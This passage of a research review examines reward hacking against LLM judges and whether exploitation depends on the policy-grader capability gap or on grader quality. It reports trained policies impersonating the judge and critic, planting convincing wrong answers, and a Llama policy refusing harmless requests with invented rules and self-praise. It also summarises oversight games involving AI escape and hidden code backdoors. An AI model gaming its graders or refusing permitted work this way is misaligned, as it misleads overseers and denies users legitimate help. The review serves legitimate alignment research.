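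The researchers also need the true scores, because a good writer explains things differently to different readers, and adapting to the grader is exploitation only if the answers get no better. At least one grader needs to be new to the policy, because otherwise the policy could have learned a separate habit for each description during training. A policy that still passed the test would be pursuing the score by exploiting whatever weakness a given grader had. That comes close to meeting Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, since the developer's goal was correct answers.

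*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), similarly separates policies that amplify surface features such as length or politeness from policies that treat the evaluator as "a manipulable object". However, its evaluator category includes both manipulating a judge and exploiting a judge's blind spots, and a policy can do the second without any model of the judge. Classifying an exploit by its target therefore doesn't establish how the policy came to use it.

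None of the three experiments varied the description of the grader in this way, so their evidence on the strict reading is indirect.

### A frozen judge of mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an LLM judge supplies the reward. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The judge was given the policy's written solution but neither the policy's hidden reasoning nor the correct answer. It voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems correctly when it attempted them itself. The policy's accuracy started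 slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-p)}}$$

Here $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $t$ and $f$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $p$ is the share of all answers it accepts. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It reveals a lenient judge better than plain accuracy does. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 680 of these along with 240 of the 300 wrong ones. The judge is right 74% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.29.

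When the policy trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The policy's accuracy peaked and then declined, which is overoptimization. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one policy on the correct answers and several with a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
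|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading the critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. This measure differs from the PGR of Burns and colleagues, which starts from the supervisor's own performance. Even with the judge alone, the policy peaked about six points above the judge's own accuracy, but a developer without the correct answers couldn't have known when to stop training.

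As the run against the judge alone went on, the policy's solutions began to rely on mathematical shortcuts, an authoritative tone and, in some cases, claims that the problem was flawed. They also began to include commentary written as if by the judge or the critic. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions when the run was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

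In one late example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile that grows during the day. Letter 8 of 9 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are still possible for the afternoon. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be done or may arrive at any point while the secretary types the remaining letters. Much of the rest of the response was made up of remarks that the critic had found no flaw and the judge had found the argument easy to follow, along with reminders of what it would take to be rewarded. The judge repeated the policy's reasoning and accepted it.

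This supports the strict reading more than anything else in the three experiments, because the response contains predictions of how a judge will react. But the policy didn't need to discover that its judge was weaker, because its prompt for writing solutions mentioned an opponent and stated that "the judge may be less capable at the task than you are". Reinforcement could also have made such passages universal if a few had appeared by chance and raised the score. And the policy insists in its response that 128 is correct, so nothing there suggests that it knew the answer was wrong.

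Kenton and colleagues also found that persuasion generalized more easily than mathematics. When they cut the training problems to a fifth, the policy trained on correct answers overfitted badly, but the ability to convince the judge still carried over fairly well to new problems. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across all questions, while mathematical skill depends more on the particular question. The policy trained to convince the judge had thus learned something general about what the judge accepts, though this could be a fixed habit that works on one judge and that the policy would not change for another.

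### A weaker judge, a deceptive prompt and a critic

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A policy trained against this judge alone exploited it sooner, using similar kinds of text, including claims that the judge was already convinced. The critic protected the weakened judge less well than the standard one. Adding a turn in which the policy answered the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of the standard judge with a critic. Drift would lead to faster exploitation of a weaker judge, since there are more errors to drift into, but a policy that modelled its judge would probably exploit it faster too.

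The runs with a deceptive prompt are more informative. Kenton and colleagues instructed the policy to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, and suggested that it solve the problem correctly in its hidden reasoning and then plant a subtle error. The policy therefore started training with a description of the judge and an assigned goal opposed to correct answers, which is about as close to strict adversarial Goodhart as a prompt can get.

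Training removed this behaviour. Accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but peaked at a similar level, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than fooling the judge. With the weakened judge and no critic, the policy later exploited the judge, but more slowly than a policy that was never instructed to deceive. Kenton and colleagues think that it first had to learn to disregard the instruction, which took about 20% of the training steps. The exploitation therefore did not require an explicit aim to deceive, and having one did not speed it up. They call this a relatively mild test, and an aim acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove.

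The critic was the same model in a second role, and its reward was the share of the votes the solution lost. With the critic present, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Solutions from late in training still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but the other exploits were absent. Gentler training may explain part of this stability, because these runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. It can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and stayed there.

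The critic also exploited the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it received no reward when every vote went to the solution. The reward overrode this instruction, as it had the deceptive prompt. Ordinary reinforcement would produce these results whether or not the model being trained understands the judge.

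### When the judge and the policy are the same model

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3-4B both to write answers and to judge them. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school math questions and scored them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model write its answers in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off.

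On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. A simple identity shows where the increase came from. As before, let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, and $t$ and $f$ the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

$$\text{pass rate} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Before training, $t$ was about 96% and $f$, the false-positive rate, was about 65%, which gives a pass rate of 0.21 × 0.96 + 0.79 × 0.65, or 72%. With accuracy flat and $t$ close to its limit, only an increase in $f$ could raise the pass rate much, and $f$ reached about 91%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, because the pass rate can't exceed 100%. In a test where the policy used its normal reasoning and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only about 9 points.

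Since the same model was both policy and judge, training might have made the judge more lenient. Zhou checked this by having the original judge score wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They had also become shorter on average, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic, so a preference for long answers can't explain the increase.

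DPO can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the grader, as Rafailov and colleagues found, so Zhou ran a control with the same algorithm and data in which the preferred answers exactly matched the correct one. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. In the corresponding run with the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflated pass rate therefore came from optimizing against the judge.

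About 28% of the answers that the judge accepted before training were correct (0.21 × 0.96 ÷ 0.72). If training had only selected among existing answers, the policy should have reproduced this mixture and gained about seven points in accuracy, but Zhou's policy gained nothing. This is probably because it could not learn much mathematics from so few questions (even exact-match rewards added only three points) but could easily learn what a correct answer looks like. Kenton and colleagues' results on smaller datasets fit this explanation.

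The errors Zhou's policy learned to make also misled judges that were not used in its training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the original judge model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

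If the policy had tailored its answers to a detailed model of one judge, those answers should have misled mainly that judge. They also misled other judges, which suggests that the policy drifted toward kinds of answers that many LLM judges misgrade. This isn't decisive, because a policy could also have a model of LLM judges in general. When Zhou trained the policy against the unanimous verdict of all three judges, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

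Zhou found the same failure with best-of-n, which involves no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judged them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 points above the true pass rate on unit tests. With 16 to choose from, it was 59 points above, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection among the model's ordinary mistakes was therefore enough to widen the gap, which counts against the strict reading as an explanation of judge exploitation in general.

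Chance also affected whether the inflation appeared. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge, three of the five runs showed the inflation and two did not, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. We would expect this more if the policy has to find answers that the judge overrates by trial and error than if it can work out the judge's weaknesses.

### Making the judge answer first

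Zhou's remedy shows that the error the policy had found came from the judge relying on the answer in front of it, not from an inability to do the mathematics. A prompt that told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring left the false-positive rate at 72%. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer first and accept only a matching one, the rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was in view the whole time.

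Zhou also trained a policy with a reward from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these questions. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy became no more accurate.

However, having the judge answer first helps only if the judge can do the task. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the questions when it was free to reason, while the policy solved about 20% with its reasoning switched off. The judge was therefore stronger than the policy, which is the reverse of weak supervision. On the programming problems, answering first made things slightly worse for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, it reduced the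 gap with 16 programs from 38 points to 23. A supervisor weaker than its policy would often be in the same position as the smaller judge.

### Judges that reason, and outputs that mislead them

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended requests, which usually lack the checkable answers that competition problems and grade-school mathematics have. As in Gao and colleagues' design, they used a larger model, here gpt-oss-120b, in place of ground truth. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used the scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 models as judges. They then used reinforcement learning to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

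Some of the judges gave only a score. Policies trained against them soon earned nearly the maximum score from the training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With a larger judge, the fall came later and the peak was higher. Liu and colleagues tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the largest judge, and none prevented the fall. Drift explains this pattern as well as it explains Gao and colleagues' curves.

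Other judges learned to copy the larger model's reasoning as well as its scores, so they reasoned before scoring. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions seemed to avoid the problem, because their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. Those scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs from one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found the same strategy throughout. The model refused harmless requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added its own favourable assessment. gpt-oss-120b had already been instructed to give very low scores to outputs crafted to win high ones, and further changes to its instructions aimed at this pattern made no difference.

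The rising scores therefore don't show that reasoning judges resist exploitation, because the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, was no longer a usable measure of quality. It probably failed along with the smaller judges because they had learned to imitate its reasoning, so a policy that exploited their weaknesses also exploited some of the larger model's. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, as they had with the judges that only gave scores.

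Tests on fixed examples did not predict the difference. After fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet only the policies trained against the smaller judge misled gpt-oss-120b.

The Llama policy's outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the experiment's training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The other two policies scored much lower, so the result depends on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, OpenAI, and may therefore share weaknesses.

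These outputs look more adversarial than answers that are merely long or confident, because part of the text serves only to influence an evaluator. The policies had trained on ordinary user requests, so they probably didn't get the idea of addressing an evaluator from the prompts. But training could produce such text without any plan, by eventually finding a pattern that scores well and reinforcing it. Liu and colleagues interpret the rapid rise in scores as the discovery of a strategy after enough exploration. Gao and colleagues had suggested that adversarial Goodhart might come with sudden changes, so the timing is consistent with both explanations. To show whether the policy was adapting to its particular grader, researchers would need to compare graders with different weaknesses.

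### What remains of the claim that adversarial Goodhart dominates

In the loose sense, the failure is adversarial almost by definition. If a policy's score rises while its quality doesn't, some search has found the grader's errors, whatever the mechanism.

The claim that the failure is adversarial in the strict sense is unproven. Drift is enough to explain the convincing arithmetic errors in Zhou's experiment. It could also explain the text that impersonates a judge or invents a rule, but that text would be explained at least as well if the policy had a model of the grader. It would be unwise to assume that capable models never use such a model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by learning how its scorer worked.

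The distinction affects what a developer can check. A policy that has drifted makes the same mistakes no matter who grades it, so careful readers or a set of true answers will reveal them. Liu and colleagues discovered their policy's strategy by reading its outputs. A policy that models its grader could do honest work for careful auditors and exploit only the weak judge. Using a second LLM judge as the auditor is risky in either case, because Zhou's policy and Liu and colleagues' policy both misled judges they had never trained against.

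There is a strong argument that the two setups fail differently, even if the strict version of that claim turns out to be false. A student learning from fixed labels gains nothing by writing text that imitates the grader's verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' run against the judge alone, policy search spread such text to about 90% of solutions within the first third of the run. Defenders of the single-problem view can reply that the policy must first have produced something like it by chance, or the reward could not have reinforced it. The text's origin is then unremarkable, but it is still not the kind of mistake that a student learns from fixed labels.

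To show that one mechanism dominates, researchers would also have to measure how much of the lost accuracy it causes. Nearly every late solution in the run against the judge alone contained impersonation, but many also contained plausible mathematical shortcuts, and the judge might have accepted those solutions without the extra commentary. Researchers could test this by deleting the commentary and having the judge score the solutions again. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand which exploits the critic prevents, or how those exploits work in individual solutions.

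## Does a stronger policy exploit a grader more, or does the grader's quality decide?

If the two setups fail in different ways, exploitation should get worse as the policy becomes more capable relative to its grader. Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On this *gap account*, the damage depends on how far the policy's ability exceeds the grader's. On the rival *grader account*, it depends on how well the grader tells right answers from wrong ones, and the policy's strength matters little.

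If exploitation depends on the capability gap between policy and grader, a grader that works with this year's model may fail with next year's, and developers have to improve graders as fast as policies. If it depends on the grader's quality instead, a reliable grader stays useful as policies improve.

### Why most experiments fit both accounts

Many experiments change only the grader. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes one 7-billion-parameter policy trained against reward models of several sizes. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but answer length was much more stable when it had 72 billion. Both accounts predict this, because a larger reward model is a better grader and is also stronger relative to the policy. For the same reason, both predict that Kenton and colleagues'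 policy would exploit a weakened judge sooner, as it did.

Changing only the policy doesn't solve the problem, because the grader's reliability changes too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model check a sample of solutions from all 15. No model was trained against a checker. The checkers rejected wrong solutions less often when stronger models had written them. Rejection rates didn't vary consistently with problem difficulty, so the pattern probably isn't just due to strong models failing mainly on hard problems. This is good evidence for the gap account on fixed outputs, and it means a grader's accuracy depends partly on which model wrote the answers.

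A crossed design varies both the policy and the grader. Suppose two policies have abilities of 1 and 2 on some scale, and two graders have abilities of 3 and 4. If the weaker policy is paired with the weaker grader and the stronger policy with the stronger grader, the ability gap is 2 in both pairs. If exploitation depends only on the gap, it should be equal in the two pairs. If it depends only on the grader's ability, the pair with the better grader should show less.

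### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively, after a short round of fine-tuning on worked solutions. Wang then trained each policy by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, against a frozen judge that was given the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. The reward was a calibrated score for how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The policies were paired with eight judges from four model families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo-2), giving 12 policy-judge pairs with two to four runs each.

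Before training, Wang measured each judge's discrimination by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

To measure exploitation, Wang set a threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. If $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at that threshold before training, and $f$ is the share it accepts later, the *fooled fraction* is

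$$h = \frac{f-f_0}{1-f_0}$$

For example, if the judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later, $h$ is about 0.81, because the policy has moved the judge's acceptance rate 81% of the way from 27% to 100%. The *depth* of exploitation is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150, and the *onset* is the step at which $h$ passes a chosen level and stays above it for two consecutive measurements.

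| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Onset (*h* = 0.3) | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 17 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 19 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 34 | 0.80 |
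| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 23 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 13 | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 18 | 0.98 |

The judges accepted more and more answers, but no pair's held-out accuracy rose by more than four percentage points, averaged over runs. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's held-out answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted errors were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic mistake. In one, the policy correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

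To check whether such small policies could learn anything from so short a run, Wang ran a *gold-reward control*, which used the same training procedure but rewarded correct answers. The larger policy gained 5.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller policy, which is used in seven of the 12 pairs, gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so its accuracy might have stayed flat even with a perfect judge.

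Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Policies exploited the more discriminating judges less deeply. Wang also calculated how far each judge was ahead of its policy:

$$\text{judge's lead} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}}$$

Here "accuracy" is the policy's accuracy before training. The correlation between this lead and depth was only −0.30, and its interval includes zero (−0.80 to 0.34).

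### Two comparisons that contradict the gap account

Before the second stage of the experiment, Wang specified two comparisons in which the pair with the larger lead had the weaker judge. If the gap account is right, the policy in that pair should take at least as long to exploit its judge as the policy in the other pair, and should exploit it no more deeply.

| Pair with the larger lead | Pair with the smaller lead | Leads | Time to reach *h* = 0.5 | Difference in depth |
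|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 1.5B policy, Qwen 7B judge | 2.40 and 1.49 | 3.5 times shorter with the larger lead | 0.40 deeper |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 1.5B judge | 1.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 1.76 and 0.99 | 1.9 times shorter with the larger lead | 0.32 deeper |

Both results are evidence against the gap account. The 3.5 figure probably exaggerates the difference, because with the 7-billion-parameter judge, $h$ stopped rising at a level just below 0.5. At a level of 0.3, the ratios are 2.6 and 1.6, though Wang added this comparison after seeing most of the results.

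Pairing the same judge with a stronger policy didn't consistently make exploitation faster or deeper. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy reached 0.5 about twice as fast, but the two policies reached 0.3 at about the same time. Exploitation was equally deep for both once Wang corrected for right answers that the scoring program had misread. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took about 30% longer to reach 0.3. Yet the larger policy's errors were harder to detect from the start. All four judges that graded both policies had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, as Zhou and colleagues' results would suggest.

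### What the twelve pairs can't settle

These results favour the grader account but don't establish it. With only two policies, the judge's lead is its AUC on another scale minus one of two constants, so the two measures are hard to tell apart. AUC's correlation with depth was 0.38 lower than the lead's (interval −0.95 to 0.00), and its correlation with onset was 0.36 higher (interval 0.00 to 0.91). Both intervals reach zero, and Wang notes that they are too narrow because the pairs share judges and policies. Adding a third and fourth policy would help separate the two measures more than adding another judge.

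AUC also doesn't capture everything that makes a judge exploitable. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy faced two judges with almost the same AUC, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. It took 34 steps to reach 0.3 with the Llama judge and 18 with the Qwen judge, and it exploited the Qwen judge more deeply. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, exploitation depth ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

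The more serious limit is that almost every judge was at least as large as its policy. The only smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, compared with 61% for the policy, so it was hardly weaker at the task. It also came from a different model family and used a different prompt format. The policy exploited it about as deeply as it did the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, but both depths were so close to 1 that any effect of the gap between policy and judge could hardly have shown.

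Wang committed to a written plan before each stage and lists the departures from it. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction. Nobody has yet reported an independent replication.

### Larger policies against the same grader

Larger models trained on harder questions show a similar pattern. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 policies to answer medical questions. A verifier model checked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the verifier's newly credited criteria three frontier models unanimously rejected.

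With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rejected share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. When the 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a better verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The verifier's quality therefore affected the share much more than the policy's size, which made no visible difference even when it more than quadrupled. However, GPT-4o-mini is probably not much weaker than even the largest of these policies.

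The better verifier didn't solve the whole problem. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original, partly because the trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise. A verifier can apply its criteria correctly and still reward worse answers if the criteria omit something important. Grader quality therefore depends on what the grader is asked to check as well as how accurately it checks.

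Stronger policies sometimes exploit a grader less. A likely reason is that they can more often earn the reward by doing the task as intended. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding models on tests they can see and on held-out tests. Nearly all do well on the visible tests, and scores drop less on the held-out tests for stronger models, though they drop somewhat even for the strongest. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports less hacking in larger policies, but a 32-billion-parameter policy still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the better reward and clean data.

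### When more capable agents did worse

Older evidence suggests instead that a stronger policy exploits a flawed grader more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

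In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep commutes short, but the agent's reward increased with average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption, while larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which kept the main road fast but left the merging passengers stuck. Testing only small networks would have given little warning of this behavior.

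Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. Finer control of the cars lowered the true reward, as did longer training in the Atari game, eventually. More accurate information about infections in the epidemic lowered it slightly. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were still positively correlated, so a developer couldn't have ruled out the problem by checking their correlation.

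Because each reward was a fixed formula, the experiment can't compare the two accounts across graders. It does rule out the strongest form of the grader account, that the policy's ability never matters. The four cases where the true reward didn't fall show that greater ability isn't enough to cause harm.

The difference from the newer results may come from which outputs earn the highest reward. In the traffic case, no way of merging could score as high as blocking the slip road, so a better optimizer was bound to do worse on the true goal. On a mathematics problem, a correct solution usually scores about as well as a convincing wrong one, and a stronger policy can find correct solutions more often. If this explanation is right, greater ability is most dangerous when the grader scores some bad outputs above every good one.

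### Varying both sizes in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of both the policy and the judge over a wider range. ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, rejected an earlier version, and they released a new one in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using DPO on fresh pairs of stories compared by a judge with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the true score as an Elo rating, which converts wins and losses into points.

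With a policy of 4 billion parameters, results kept improving as the judge grew well beyond the policy's size. When the judge gave only a verdict, peak ratings were 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion. Results improved less steadily when the judge reasoned first, with peaks of 1,507 at 8 billion and 1,451 at 14 billion.

The effect of the policy's size depended on the type of judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that gave only verdicts, larger policies reached higher ratings. With a reasoning judge of the same size, the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline much earlier, after around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones around step 460, near the end of the run. This is some of the clearest support for the gap account from language-model training, though Raychev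 and colleagues caution that it doesn't identify the cause. The same pattern could appear if larger policies simply learn faster.

Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to results from 16 combinations of policy and judge. With verdict-only judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. With reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116. But these ratings measure the quality of the stories, not how much the policy exploited its judge, and a larger policy would probably write better stories anyway. The researchers also didn't test every combination of sizes.

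A judge's accuracy on fixed examples poorly predicted its value in training. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often on existing stories, but the verdict-only judges produced higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two types of judge were trained by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference.

The reference model is also a weak point, because it gives only verdicts and comes from the same family as the judges it favoured. A different, larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the verdict-only runs 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated point of a verdict-only run began with the same line.

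### Oversight as a contest between ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turn the idea of a capability gap into a formula. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it, and give each an Elo rating for its role. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, then

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

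An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. Each model's game rating depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. If a model is too weak to play the game, a little more general ability doesn't raise its game rating. Once it can play, its game rating rises linearly with general ability until it plays as well as the game allows.

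On the straight part, let $u$ be the overseer's general rating and $u+\Delta$ its opponent's, and let $m_G$ and $m_H$ be the slopes of their lines. The difference that decides the game is then

$$E_H - E_G = c + m_H\,\Delta + (m_H-m_G)\,u$$

where $c$ is a constant for the game. If the slopes are equal, the last term vanishes and only the gap $\Delta$ matters. If $m_H$ is zero, the expression reduces to $c - m_G u$ and only the overseer's ability matters. The gap account and the grader account are therefore two special cases of one model, and the slopes determine which applies.

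Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games:

- **Debate:** a judge picks the right side after two models argue. Stronger judges did better, but the debaters' ratings stayed flat.
- **Wargames:** a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company. Stronger monitors did better, but stronger escapers did not.
- **Mafia:** villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. Both roles improved with ability, the villagers faster.
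- **Backdoor Code:** a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program. The model hiding the flaw gained more from ability than the reviewer did.

The Debate and Wargames results thus resemble what the grader account predicts, although the paper is usually read as supporting the gap account. Backdoor Code is the most worrying for overseers, but the stronger models there won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended, not because they were better at hiding flaws.

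The paper also estimates the success of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. When the final model is 400 points above the first overseer and the number of steps is optimal, the estimated success rates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing.

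These estimates provide little direct evidence about policy search, because the models played from prompts and none of them trained against its overseer. Engels and colleagues propose testing the framework on RLHF next.

### A policy far ahead of its grader

A policy can exploit a grader that is larger or stronger than itself. The 7-billion-parameter judge in Wang's experiment was up to 15 times as large as the policy, yet it ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy misled much stronger judges.

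A policy stronger than its grader can still improve. Kenton and colleagues' policy became more accurate than its judge before its accuracy declined. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy to write summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter reward model as the grader. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, rose from 46.4% to 87.3%. This was a single run and didn't test whether a larger gap between policy and grader increases exploitation, but it shows that a sevenfold difference in size doesn't guarantee failure.

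Much larger capability gaps between policy and grader remain almost untested, and they are hard to test fairly. A model that is far worse than the policy at a task is usually also bad at judging that task. Wang rejected two smaller judges because they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (one had an AUC of 0.581). If a policy exploits such a judge, the cause could be the size of the gap or the judge's poor discrimination.

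To separate the effect of the policy's strength from that of the grader's quality, researchers need graders that can't solve a problem but can reliably check a solution. For example, a weak model might check the steps of a formal proof that it couldn't have written. Researchers could then keep the grader's initial accuracy the same while training several policies of increasing strength. The result might not carry over to tasks like medical advice or long reports, where checking is much harder.

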